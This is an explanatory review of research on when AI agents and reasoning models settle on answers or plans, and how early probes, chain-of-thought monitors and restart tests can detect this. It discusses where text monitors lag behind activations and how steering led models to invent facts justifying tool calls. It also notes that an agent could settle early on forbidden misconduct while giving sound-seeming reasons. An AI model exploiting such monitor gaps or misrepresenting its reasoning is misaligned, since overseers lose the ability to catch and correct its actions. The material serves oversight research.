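# When AI agents commit to a course of action, and how early oversight must act

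## What it means for an agent to commit, and why timing matters to oversight

An AI agent is a program that works on a task over many steps, choosing each step based on the result of the last. In most current agents, a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, chooses the steps. The model receives an observation, such as a user's request, the contents of a file or a camera image. It often writes reasoning text, called a chain of thought, and then takes an action, such as running a command, querying a database, sending an email or moving a robot arm. The result becomes the next observation, and the loop repeats. One complete attempt at a task is a run (also called a "trajectory" or "rollout"), and the part of a run up to a given step is a prefix.

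An agent commits when it settles on one answer, plan or approach. Often nothing in the transcript marks this step. The commitment point is the step after which the agent's answer or course no longer changes if nobody interferes.

Timing matters because people increasingly supervise agents mid-task. Anthropic tracks how long its coding agent, Claude Code, works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. It finds that these stretches are growing longer. Users who don't approve each action need another way to learn that a run has gone wrong while they can still intervene.

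A monitor is a person or program that watches a run and raises an alarm. Some monitors read the transcript. Others use a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to detect a property, such as whether the run will fail, from the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text.

The usual measure of a monitor's accuracy is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that the monitor scores a random failed run above a random successful one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Suppose four runs have reached step ten. The monitor gives 0.9 and 0.4 to the two that will fail, and 0.6 and 0.2 to the two that will succeed. The failed run scores higher in three of the four possible pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 0.75. Yet an alarm that stops runs scoring above 0.5 would stop one failing run and one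 successful one. This AUROC also applies only to step ten. The same monitor might score 0.5 at step two and 0.95 at the last step, when the transcript already contains a failed test and the warning is of little use.

### Three moments in one run

Talk of "catching a failure early" often conflates three moments: when the agent settles on a course of action, when a monitor can tell that something is wrong, and when a correction stops being worthwhile. The invented example below distinguishes them. It adapts an illustration from *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a study of when it helps to give an agent information missing from its instructions.

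A company asks an agent for a report on third-quarter sales, a job that takes 40 actions. The company's financial year starts in April, so its third quarter runs from October to December. The agent opens the request, lists the available data and, at action 3, queries the sales from July to September, the third quarter of the calendar year. It then builds tables and charts. At action 12 it opens a summary from the finance department, and the monitor raises an alarm because the summary's totals do not match the agent's.

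The agent committed to its course at action 3. One could check this by restarting it many times from the point after each action. Perhaps half the restarts after action 2 would pick the right months, but none after action 3 would. The monitor could not tell which course the agent had taken until action 12. By then, the faulty query and eight of the nine actions after it relied on the wrong dates, the exception being loading a slide template.

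A correction stops helping once the agent has too few actions left to redo the work that rested on the error and still finish. Suppose the system cuts off every run at 50 actions. If the agent is corrected right after action 12, it has to redo nine actions and finishes the report after 49 in total. If the correction comes one action later, the total is 50. If it comes two actions later, the total is 51, and the run ends without a report. The point of no return, the latest moment at which a correction still gives a better result than none, is therefore right after action 13. The lead time, the gap between an alarm and the event it should prevent, is a single action, so a person who takes a minute to read the alarm while the agent carries on will miss the chance. If the company raises the limit to 100 actions, the commitment and the alarm stay where they were, but a correction now helps almost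 until the agent sends the report.

Gulati and colleagues put the same idea into a formula. They define commitment, C(t), as the fraction of the actions taken up to step t that causally depend on the missing fact. If the fact would have been worth V(0) at the start, its value at step t is at most V(0) × (1 − C(t)). In the example, C(12) is 9/12, so if knowing the right quarter from the outset would have raised the chance of a correct report by 40 percentage points, learning it after action 12 would raise that chance by at most 10 points. The bound rests on the assumption that nobody can undo a committed action. That is reasonable for an email to the board but too pessimistic for a database query, which the agent can run again if it has enough actions left.

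Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for comparable moments in real runs in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*. They took a coding agent's failed attempts at software repairs, rebuilt the state of the computer at many points in each attempt, and had the agent continue repeatedly from each point. The share of continuations that succeed estimates the agent's chance of success from that point. The "decisive step" is the one with the largest drop in this estimate, and the "first symptom" is the first visible sign of failure, such as a failing test, after the agent has begun to edit code. In 47 failed runs, the median decisive step came 28% of the way through.

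The point of no return, as they too call it, came a median of six steps later. They mean the step from which the agent, left alone, has almost no chance of success. That is closer to a measure of how firmly the failure has set in. An agent past that step might still recover if somebody told it what it had got wrong. Their continuations cannot show whether it would, because those continuations added nothing to the agent's history.

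### The worry as an argument

The case for early oversight has three premises:

1. The agent settles its course early in the run.
2. The signs that a monitor could act on appear only later.
3. By the time they appear, a correction no longer helps.

If all three premises are true, a monitor that waits for signs of trouble acts too late, and overseers have to check the agent before it commits to a course of action, or prevent it from committing. Researchers can test each premise separately, and any one could be false even if the other two are true.

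Shen and colleagues found some evidence that agents settle early. In 35 of their 47 runs, the decisive step came at or before the agent's first edit, while it was still reading files and forming a diagnosis. A weaker second agent gave nearly the same median position for that step, 27%. But in 30 of the 47 runs, no single step accounted for even half of the loss in the agent's chance of success. The chance fell over many steps, and it is doubtful that such runs have a commitment point in any useful sense. The sample is also narrow, because it comes from the 21 tasks, out of 150, that the agent solved in two to six of eight attempts. The agent failed every attempt on 28 others, so it had no chance of success to lose during those runs. Settling also does not mean that the agent is wrong. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) compares a model's internal states across repeated runs of the same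 task, and reports that correct and confidently wrong behaviour can look equally stable.

The claim that signs of failure come late would be wrong if a probe could detect a coming failure in the agent's activations before anything showed in the text. The claim could also be too optimistic, because 7 of the 47 runs never produced an explicit failure signal. Hindsight does not help much. When Shen and colleagues gave four language-model judges the full transcripts and asked for the first mistake, only 7 of 188 answers named the decisive step.

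Another reason to expect oversight to come late is that a monitor has less evidence the earlier it intervenes. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026) describes a monitor that steps in after a coding agent proposes an action but before the action runs. The monitor therefore can't use the action's result, which is the best evidence of whether the action was a good idea.

Whether late correction fails depends on the budget, what the agent can reverse, and the kind of error. Gulati and colleagues found that the value of a correction decays much faster for some missing facts than for others. Early correction can fail too. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) reports experiments in which nearly all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, in runs where the agent would have succeeded without intervention.

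The premises also have to be true of the same runs. Evidence that coding agents settle early and that robots show warning signs late does not justify early checks on either. Almost all of the evidence concerns agents that fail at a task, whereas much of the interest in oversight concerns misconduct, where an agent competently does something its users would forbid. Such an agent may well settle early, but it may also leave no failing test or mismatched total, so figures on failure are at best a rough guide to misconduct.

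### Why agents commit at all

An agent that never settled on anything would escape the worry, but it would also get little done. The philosopher Michael Bratman (1987) built a theory of intention around this point, treating intentions as elements of larger, partial plans. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), he asked why people form intentions for the future instead of making each decision when it comes up. One reason is that deliberation takes time, and there is often little of it at the moment of action. The other is that intentions help people coordinate with others and with their own later activities. In his example, once he intends to fly home on Sunday evening, his wife can plan to meet him, and he has only to decide how to reach the airport. He rules out an afternoon limousine because he has arranged to see a friend then, which leaves a cab or a bus.

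This works only if agents do not readily reconsider their intentions. Bratman imagines arriving at a theatre and finding that tickets are more expensive than he expected. He might change his mind if he stopped to think it over, but doing so takes time and effort that the gain may not justify. Nobody can weigh that trade-off every time, so people rely on habits, which Bratman judges by how well they serve over the long run. He still thinks people should reconsider when changing course is obviously worth the trouble.

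Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack turned the theory into a design for artificial agents. Cariani explains in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* that the agent ignores options that conflict with its current plan unless an override lets one through for deliberation. The override has to take much less computation than deliberation, or the agent might as well deliberate all the time, so it will make mistakes. Much the same is true of a monitor that decides when to call in a human reviewer.

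How much an agent decides is separate from how firmly it holds to its decisions. *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer* (2026) connects the hasty decisions of coding agents with the older least-commitment principle in AI planning, citing Daniel Weld's 1994 account. A least-commitment planner decides only what its constraints force it to decide. For example, a traveller must buy a plane ticket and a guidebook before leaving, but the plan need not say which to buy first. The planner records which action supplies a condition that another action needs, and fixes an order only when a further action would destroy that condition. This also leaves the planner fewer alternatives to try at each choice.

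In the invented report example, the agent could have fetched sales for every month and chosen the quarter only when it wrote the summary table. The misreading would then have affected only a few actions, though the query would have been larger.

The simplest planners of this kind assume that nothing in the world changes except through their own actions. In 1991, David Kinny and Michael Georgeff tested simulated agents in a world that does change. The agents moved around a grid and scored points by filling holes, while new holes kept appearing. "Cautious" agents reconsidered their target at every time step, "bold" agents only after reaching it, and a middle group at fixed intervals. The bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, since they wasted no time reconsidering, and the cautious agents did better when it changed very fast. Cariani prefers to call the bold agents "stubborn",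 and objects that all these policies time reconsideration by the clock, when it should depend on whether something relevant has changed.

Some language-model agents show a similar trade-off. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) prompted a Llama model to write a new plan at every step, at longer fixed intervals, or never. Performance peaked at an intermediate rate in both a Minecraft-like game and a graph-search task, and in the graph search the agent that planned at every step doubled back the most. *PilotRL* (2025) found that a smaller model trained to plan did better when it updated its plan at every step. Its success rate dropped by 14.96% when it updated every five steps instead.

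The two results may be compatible. In Paglieri and colleagues' framework, frequent replanning does less harm as the plans get better, so it would do little harm to a well-trained planner. But they propose this only as a concept and do not calculate it.

In *Replanning in Planar Pushing with Learned Dynamics* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot pushed a T-shaped block into place. It solved 33.7 of 64 tasks on average when it replanned at every step, but only 16.8 when it carried out four actions before planning again, much as robot policies do when they output a chunk of motor commands at once. The four-action schedule solved 34.2 when it used the same total computation as replanning at every step, which allowed a more thorough search each time. In that system, at least, much of the apparent harm from commitment came from searching too little before choosing a plan.

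*Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) describes an agent closer to what Bratman and Cariani have in mind. The agent works alongside a partner and replans when the partner's behaviour contradicts its expectations. It earned about the same reward as agents with simpler rules, such as replanning every ten steps. In most cases it replanned only a few times per episode, while those agents typically replanned tens of times or more than a hundred. This kind of rule keeps most of the benefit of commitment, but it cannot trigger a replan until something contradicts the agent's expectations. In the invented report, that happens at action 12, nine actions after the mistake.

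## Finding where a reasoning model settles on its answer

Commitment is easiest to measure in a reasoning model, a language model that writes a long chain of thought before it answers. A maths problem has one final answer, nothing outside the model changes while it writes, and researchers can stop the model after any sentence and make it answer immediately. If the answer stays the same from some sentence onwards, the model had settled on it by then, at least in the sense that the later sentences didn't change the answer.

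### Cutting the reasoning short

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a measurement in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*. They let the model write its full chain of thought and answer, then split the chain into n sentences and built n + 1 versions of it. The first version had no reasoning, and each later one added the next sentence until the chain was complete. Every version ended with the marker that normally closes the model's reasoning, followed by the words "Therefore, the final answer is", so the model had to answer at once.

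For each version they record p(i), the probability that the model, having seen the first i sentences, gives to the answer it reached with the full chain. The jump at sentence i is

Δ(i) = p(i) − p(i − 1)

and the commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest jump. Suppose a model writes eight sentences about a maths problem and answers 36, which is correct. The forced answers might look like this (the numbers are invented):

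| Sentences kept | Forced answer | p(i) | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 0.10 | – |
| 1 | 12 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 50 | 0.12 | −0.03 |
| 3 | 50 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 36 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 36 | 0.88 | 0.03 |
| 6 | 36 | 0.86 | −0.02 |
| 7 | 36 | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| 8 | 36 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

The largest jump comes at sentence 4, so the boundary lies halfway through the chain. That jump is 4.6 times the second largest. Scalena and colleagues found the same median ratio in 3,119 chains written by gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI (its parameters are public, so outsiders can read its activations). Confidence in those chains was mostly close to its starting or final level, so that model usually settles on its answer in one sentence rather than gradually.

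After sentences 2 and 3, the model in the example would have answered 50, which it then dropped. Such "mid-guesses" reveal an ambiguity in how the method defines p(i). The paper's main text describes it as the model's confidence in whichever answer it currently favours, while an appendix uses the probability of the final answer, as the table does. Under the first definition, a confident wrong guess could produce the largest jump, which would place the boundary at an answer the model later abandoned.

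The method also uses only the answer's first token (one of the fragments of text that a model reads and writes one at a time). A model about to write 420 can therefore appear to have settled on 49, because both may start with the token "4". Scalena and colleagues discarded chains where this happened, which removed about 9% of all chains but 57% of those that Google's gemma-4-26B-A4B wrote for one set of competition problems.

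The researchers also dropped every chain where the model was already right without reasoning, and every chain where reasoning raised the probability of the correct answer by less than 0.5. This filter matters more for interpreting the results. The first rule removes questions on which the model may have settled before writing anything, and the second removes chains in which it never became sure. The remaining chains all contain a large rise in confidence and should mostly end in correct answers. The figures therefore show when a model settles if it settles during its reasoning, but not how often that happens. They also provide little information about wrong answers, which matter most to an overseer.

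### Where the boundary falls

The tests covered gpt-oss-20b, gemma-4-26B-A4B and Alibaba's Qwen3-14B on competition mathematics (MATH-500 and the harder AIME 2025), logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond). Gemma often reached its final answer after only 13–23% of its tokens, while gpt-oss-20b reached its answer after 43–68%.

To test whether the two sides of the boundary matter differently, Scalena and colleagues took gpt-oss-20b's chains on AIME 2025 and changed a fifth of the numbers in them by up to five. When they cut the chain at the boundary and corrupted the text before it, the model still gave its original answer in 61% of runs. When they kept the whole chain and corrupted only the text after the boundary, it did so in 95%. With half of the numbers corrupted, these rates fell to 27% and 72%.

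The comparison is somewhat uneven, because a model with a corrupted ending can still read an intact derivation of its answer, while a model with a corrupted beginning has no clean copy. Heavy corruption of the later text also changed the answer in 28% of runs, so the model does use that text, though the text normally contains nothing that would change the answer.

In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also forced the model to answer after every sentence, but kept the questions it could answer at once. They counted a change of answer only if the new answer lasted for several sentences. On average across four kinds of task, the small model Qwen3-4B changed its answer in only 32% of cases and wrote 760 more tokens after the last change.

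The average hides large differences between tasks. When Qwen3-4B had to choose one tool from a fixed list, it kept its initial choice in 99% of cases. It kept its initial answer to 67% of multiple-choice questions, but to only 24% of problems with numerical answers. Gpt-oss-20b, at medium reasoning effort, kept its initial answer to 13% of the numerical problems. So it is fair to say that a model decides early when choosing a tool, but not when doing arithmetic. The tool choices may also have been stable only because one tool in the list was obviously right.

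Wrong answers often settle late. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) examines multiple-choice errors by Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reasons about images. The wrong option took a permanent lead by the midpoint of the reasoning in 33.8% of these errors, and in the second half in the rest. When the lead comes later, a monitor has more reasoning to read before the model settles on the wrong answer.

### Detecting the boundary while the model writes

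Truncation cannot serve as an alarm. It needs the finished chain, and one extra query for every sentence. Scalena and colleagues therefore trained a probe to do the same job from the activations at the end of each sentence. The probe labels each sentence as "no guess", "mid-guess" or "final guess", and fires after two "final guess" labels in a row. They trained it on chains from MATH-500 and tested it first on other problems from the same set:

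| Model | Detected | Fired early | Missed | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 92% | 6% | 0% | 9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 98% | 2% | 0% | 19% |
| gemma-4-26B-A4B | 62% | 16% | 25% | 30% |

On the other three benchmarks, which were not used to train the probe, its detection rate ranged from 69% to 99%, and it fired early in up to 21% of chains.

The detection rates overstate how well the probes work. The paper defines detection as firing within two sentences of the boundary, but the detected, early and missed shares add up to roughly 100%, which suggests that any firing after the boundary counted, however late. The delay is a more useful measure, but the paper defines it both as a number of sentences and as a share of the chain. The results are percentages, so the second definition is more likely. Gemma's probe would then typically fire almost a third of the chain too late. An appendix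 reports 95% detection and no misses for the best Gemma probe, which does not match the main results.

The probe detects whether the model has reached its final answer, not whether that answer is right, so it differs from the alarms other researchers have built to warn of agent failures.

### Choices that show before the reasoning starts

A probe may be able to find the answer even before the reasoning begins. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five chat models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible. These models reason step by step when asked, but lack the special training of reasoning models. The probe read the activations at the last token of the prompt. Its AUROC for predicting whether the model would answer "yes" or "no" was above 0.9 for most tasks, but only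 0.69–0.88 for logical deduction.

They then tried steering, which means adding a fixed vector to the model's activations as it runs. They computed the vector from the average difference between activations that preceded a "yes" and those that preceded a "no". Steering along this direction flipped answers more often than steering equally strongly in an unrelated direction.

When steering flipped a model's answer, the accompanying reasoning sometimes contained false claims or contradicted the answer. One steered model asserted that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and concluded that a sentence about him was plausible. Another noted that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest. Cox and colleagues call the first pattern confabulation and the second non-entailment. But in a random sample of 200 classified reasoning chains, 108 had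 both faults, and these looked more like damaged reasoning than a skilful defence of a fixed answer.

Choosing whether to call a tool is a closer analogue of an agent's decision. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied that choice in two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two benchmarks. Each prompt contained a user's request and a list of tools, and the model either called a tool or did something else, such as asking for more information. A simple probe predicted the choice before the model generated its first reasoning token, with an AUROC above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks.

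According to the paper's summary, steering flipped 7–79% of decisions. At the strongest setting, steering GLM towards calling a tool flipped 79% of decisions on one benchmark (BFCL) and 21% on the other (When2Call). Steering with a vector from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped none.

In one example, a user asks for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool sets the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B explains that it cannot play music. When steered towards a tool call, it notes the same limitation but then reasons its way to setting the volume to 100. Esakkiraja and colleagues had two language models judge how the steered reasoning differed from the original. Among the cases where steering towards a tool call flipped Qwen3-4B's decision on When2Call, the two judges agreed on a label in 58. In 53 of those, the steered reasoning contained invented facts, settings or user wishes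 that supported the call. When the steering was away from tool calls, the most common change was longer and more hesitant deliberation.

*Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) used a single question, which asked whether a user who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. Driving is the only sensible answer, since the car has to be there. Qwen3-8B recommended walking in 85–100% of sampled runs, depending on the system prompt and whether it reasoned first.

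In an early version of the experiment, reasoning appeared to help a lot, with error rates as low as 45%. Most of the apparent improvement came from chains that hit a 1,024-token limit before producing an answer, and it disappeared when the limit was 4,096 tokens. Anyone who measures commitment in long chains could make the same mistake.

Jo then read the model's activations with an "activation oracle", a second language model that answers questions about the first model's activations. Just before the recommendation appeared, the oracle answered "walk" for 15 of 22 runs (68%), against 17% on unrelated text. The result is fragile because the oracle's accuracy depended on how Jo worded the question. On runs where the answer was already visible, the oracle correctly named "walk" in 11 of 16 when Jo asked whether the model would say walk or drive, but in only 2 of 16 when Jo asked what answer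 the model was going to give.

### Does "decodable" mean "decided"?

A probe can predict a choice before the model has made it, so successful prediction is weaker evidence of an early decision than the titles of these papers suggest. There are at least three possible explanations for a probe's success: the activations may contain a settled choice, a first inclination that usually survives, or a feature of the question that predicts the answer. In When2Call, for instance, some prompts come with an empty list of tools, so a probe that registered only the absence of a suitable tool would predict many decisions without detecting a decision.

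The car-wash runs show why the difference between a choice and an inclination matters. Six of the 22 runs ended in the correct answer, to drive, but in five of those six the oracle read "walk" just before the recommendation appeared. If those readings were right, "walk" was decodable in runs that ended in "drive". Jo suggests that walking is the model's default and that long reasoning occasionally overrides it. Nine of the 10 correct recommendations in the whole study did come from runs with reasoning switched on, but the six correct car-wash runs are too few to settle the matter.

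The tool-calling results are consistent with this. The early prediction matched the prediction at the end of the reasoning a little over 80% of the time, so up to a fifth of the early predictions had changed by the end. The probe also became less accurate about 5% of the way into the reasoning and recovered later.

Steering changes a model's behaviour instead of only predicting it, and both steering studies show that the direction matters somewhere between the prompt and the answer. They don't show where, because both took their vector from activations before the reasoning and then kept adding it while the model wrote. Cox and colleagues acknowledge that part of the effect may come from pushing directly on the final answer token.

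One detail suggests that the reasoning is part of the route. In the strongest test on When2Call, Esakkiraja and colleagues flipped 62% of Qwen3-4B's decisions towards a tool call when the model reasoned first, but only 29% when it answered directly. If the text were mere decoration on a finished decision, switching it on should not double the effect. (Reasoning also gives the vector more tokens to act on, which may explain some of the difference.)

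Being able to decode information from a model's activations does not guarantee that changing those activations will change its answer. When Cox and colleagues repeated their experiment on gpt-oss-20b, the probe still exceeded 0.9 on one task, spotting anachronisms, but steering hardly changed any answers. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026), probes could read from Olmo-3-7B's activations whether a column carried a 1 in the addition of large numbers. Yet when Dalton replaced the activations with those from a problem with the opposite carry, none of 64 test cases produced the answer that the new carry implied. These results do not prove that the models leave the information unused, because the interventions may have targeted the wrong place.

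A more careful definition comes from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*. At each token they compute

δ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

where P(yes) is the probability that the model would continue with an affirmative verdict at that moment. The model counts as committed from the first token at which δ favours the eventual answer by at least 2, which corresponds to a probability of about 88%, provided that the preference never flips afterwards. The lead is the number of tokens between that point and the first at which a reader could tell the answer. This needs no trained probe. It also avoids a trap: if the model always picks its most probable next token, letting it continue from any midpoint reproduces the same ending, which says nothing about when it settled.

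Qwen3-4B-Instruct worked through small sums in a fixed format before giving a verdict. When it had to decide whether four numbers added up to an even total, its preference settled about 17 tokens before the verdict, which became readable around token 43. When it had to decide which of two sums was larger, its preference settled 31 tokens before the verdict, out of about 37, so it leaned one way almost from the start. It got 16% of those comparisons wrong, and in eight of the wrong runs it had committed to the wrong answer before stating it. The measure therefore tracks the answer the model will give, whether or not it is correct. Steering could nudge δ but did not reliably change the verdict.

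Zhang and colleagues conclude only that a preference among specified answers was stable before the answer appeared. This does not prove that the later text was irrelevant or dishonest. The definition is also limited for oversight, because an overseer has to wait until the run is over to check that the preference never flipped again.

### When the reasoning changes the answer

The best evidence on when a model's reasoning contributes to its answer comes from *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026). The paper compares three ways of predicting a model's final answer from part of its chain of thought: a probe on the activations, a forced answer, and a monitor. The monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was given only the text and could reply that it did not yet point to an answer. The paper calls reasoning "performative" when the probe or the forced answer reveals the final answer well before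 the text does. This shows only a gap between what the activations contain and what the text discloses, not that the model is pretending.

Boppana and colleagues applied all three methods to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, and to gpt-oss-120b. On MMLU-Redux, a broad test that relies mainly on recall, the probe predicted the final answer with high accuracy from the start, while the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. On the harder GPQA-Diamond, all three methods began near chance and improved together. The researchers also compared how fast the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose over the chain. The difference, which is zero when both rise at the same rate, was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond for DeepSeek-R1, and 0.435 and 0.227 for gpt-oss-120b. Even on hard questions, then, gpt-oss-120b's text lagged noticeably behind what the probe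 could detect.

Other results also suggest that the written reasoning contributes to the answer. Cox and colleagues' early probe was weakest on logical deduction, the task where reasoning helped most. Gemma 2 9B got 65% of those questions right without reasoning and 90% with it. Dalton gave each of three versions of Olmo-3-7B the chains of thought that the other versions had written. Chains from the version with the most training raised the accuracy of all three, so the answer depended on something in the written text. When Scalena and colleagues stopped gpt-oss-20b as soon as their probe fired, its accuracy on the ZebraLogic puzzles fell from 97% to 86%, while stopping early saved only 6% of the tokens.

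The studies seem to disagree about what determines how early a model settles. Boppana and colleagues find that difficulty does, while Scalena and colleagues find that the choice of model matters more. The filter used by Scalena and colleagues may explain much of this difference. It dropped the questions that a model could answer without reasoning, which removed the easy cases where Boppana and colleagues found the largest gaps.

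How difficult a question is depends on the model. Among versions of DeepSeek-R1 from 1.5 to 671 billion parameters, the probe could predict answers to the same questions earlier in the largest model than in the smaller ones. This evidence comes from one model family on one benchmark, but if the pattern holds, more tasks will become easy for models as they improve, and models will more often settle on an answer before their text shows it.

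### What a monitor can learn from the text alone

When a task is easy for the model, a monitor that reads only the chain of thought will usually detect the model's answer later than a probe would. On hard tasks, it may do nearly as well as a probe. This is fairly reassuring if the concern is mistakes on difficult problems, but less so if the concern is misconduct, because harmful actions can be easy. Decisions about whether to use a tool appear to resemble the easy questions more than the hard ones.

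Words of doubt don't reliably show whether a model is still deciding. Scalena and colleagues counted sentences that began with markers such as "wait" or "but", and found them about as common after the boundary as before it, so a model that writes "wait, let me check" may have settled on its answer long before. Expressions of doubt do carry some information about the chain as a whole. In 215 of 522 chains by DeepSeek-R1, the probe started at least 90% confident and never fell below that level. Backtracking, reconsideration and sudden realisations were less than half as frequent per step in those chains as in the rest. But Boppana and colleagues could not find a consistent link between when doubt appeared in the text and when the probe's reading shifted. A monitor can reasonably treat frequent reconsideration as a sign that the model was unsure at some point, but can't use it to tell when the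 model decided.

Much of the bad reasoning in the steering experiments had faults that a reader could check, such as the claims that Messi is a basketball player and that a volume control plays songs. In the lime example, the premises were true but the conclusion contradicted them. A text monitor therefore has a better chance of catching bad reasoning if it compares each claim with the user's request and the tool descriptions, and checks whether the conclusion follows, than if it judges whether the model seems to be thinking carefully. This would not catch a model that settled early on a harmful action and gave sound reasons for it.

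A monitor that reads the chain of thought can still block an action the model settled on in its first sentence, as long as the system holds back each action until the monitor has read the reasoning behind it. While the model is only writing its reasoning, it has not yet run a command or sent an email. But when the model commits early, the later text is weaker evidence of how it reached its decision.

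A settled answer may also remain open to correction. Cox and colleagues took questions that the chat models had answered correctly and replaced the reasoning with a version containing a subtle mistake. On the anachronism task, where the early probe was almost perfect, the models switched to the wrong answer in 52–78% of cases. On questions about acceptable social behaviour, where the probe did just as well, they switched in only 10–38%. An early probe can therefore predict an answer equally well whether the model holds it loosely or firmly. An experiment that started from a wrong answer and added a correct argument at different points in the chain would be more useful to an overseer.

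## Finding where a tool-using agent settles on an approach

Researchers can make a model answer a maths problem early, but an agent that repairs software or searches the web has no single answer to give. It settles on a diagnosis, a source or a file to edit, and it can pursue the same approach through different commands. Researchers therefore either repeat a task and check whether the model's internal states are similar across runs, or save a run partway through, continue it many times from that point and count the outcomes.

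### Comparing repeated runs

Mehta and Datta compare repeated runs in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*. At the last token the model writes in a given step, they record its hidden state, the activations of one layer as a list of numbers. They compare the hidden states u and v of two runs by cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

This equals 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For n runs of one task, the measure is the average over all pairs of runs:

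Sim = [2 / (n(n − 1))] × Σ cos(hᵢ, hⱼ), summed over all pairs i < j

Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, and the hidden states of three runs after step 4 were (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). The cosines between pairs are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.96, so the similarity, which is their mean, is 0.79. If the third run had matched the second exactly, the similarity would be 0.87.

Mehta and Datta call high similarity "representational commitment". They test whether it is related to the agent's behaviour by comparing it with the variation in run length, measured as the standard deviation divided by the mean. For example, runs of 4, 5 and 6 steps score 0.2, and runs of 4, 10 and 16 steps score 0.6. If similar hidden states mean that the agent has settled on an approach, run length should vary less on questions with higher similarity, giving a negative correlation (r).

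In the main experiment, Llama-3.1-70B answered 100 questions from HotpotQA ten times each, using tools to search for and retrieve documents. Half were easy yes-or-no comparisons, and half were hard questions that needed at least two retrievals. The expected link was absent at steps 1 and 2, appeared at step 3, peaked at step 4 (r = −0.35) and weakened at step 5. The peak is somewhat uncertain because only 65 questions had enough data at step 5, compared with 94 at step 4.

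On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several unstated reasoning steps, the link was much stronger and peaked at step 3 (r = −0.83). Those runs averaged about five steps, compared with about 12 on HotpotQA. The agent therefore seems to have settled a third of the way through the HotpotQA runs and past the middle of the StrategyQA runs.

Three further results limit the measure's usefulness to an overseer. The link on HotpotQA came entirely from the easy questions (r = −0.57), with none on the hard ones (r = −0.02). Most of the link also arose because runs that retrieve similar text end up in similar states. The similarity of the retrieved text predicted steady behaviour better than the hidden states did (r = −0.63), and once Mehta and Datta controlled for it, the hidden states added almost nothing to the prediction. Finally, the measure did not separate right answers from repeated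 wrong ones. Mehta and Datta compared 62 questions that the agent usually got right with 21 on which it mostly repeated the same wrong answer. Average similarity was about 0.90 in one group and 0.93 in the other, and the two groups overlapped.

They also tried to make the agent commit. They copied each run up to step 3 and then added either an instruction to choose a strategy and stick to it, a neutral passage of the same length, or nothing. The instruction reduced the variation in run length by 28% compared with the neutral passage. It reduced the variation by 15% compared with adding nothing, but this was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Accuracy was 91% with the instruction and 92% with nothing added. The agent still failed all four questions that it had consistently got wrong.

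The measure therefore detects stability across a group of runs, but not whether the agent is wrong or settled too early. Showing that it settled too early would require evidence that the agent had not yet seen and that would have changed its course, and the experiments did not test for this. Because the measure compares runs, it also cannot identify when the agent committed in a single run. It may be most useful for finding tasks on which an agent behaves erratically. Using three partial runs per question, a classifier distinguished questions on which the agent behaved consistently from those on which its behavior varied, with an AUROC of 0.81, though this figure appears to exclude the ambiguous middle 60% of questions.

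### Continuing a run from a saved point

A more direct test is the one that Shen and colleagues used to find decisive steps. The agent continues many times from step t, with the same messages and files, and the share of continuations that succeed estimates

V(t) = P(success | the run up to step t)

If V(t) has moved close to 0 or 1, little that the agent does later will change the outcome.

Suppose a program has a bug in its parser, but the agent sometimes blames the cache. In one failed run, researchers save the state every four steps and continue 20 times from each point (the numbers are invented):

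| Restart after step | Continuations that edit the cache | Continuations that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| 4 | 10 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| 8 | 19 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| 12 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The agent settled on the wrong diagnosis somewhere between steps 4 and 8, and restarting it after steps 5, 6 and 7 would narrow this down. The drop from 10 successes to 9 could easily be chance, because with 20 restarts and a true success rate of one half, the standard error is 11 percentage points. Even 0 successes out of 20 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%.

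The middle column matters because success rates show when the outcome is settled, and the agent may settle on an approach at a different time. If editing the cache fixed the bug half the time, V(t) could stay near 0.5 long after the agent had stopped considering the parser. On a very easy task, V(t) is close to 1 from the start, whichever approach the agent takes. Such tasks are common. In the experiments by Shen and colleagues, the coding agent succeeded in every attempt on 77 of the 150 tasks, so success rates on those tasks could reveal almost nothing about when it settled on an approach.

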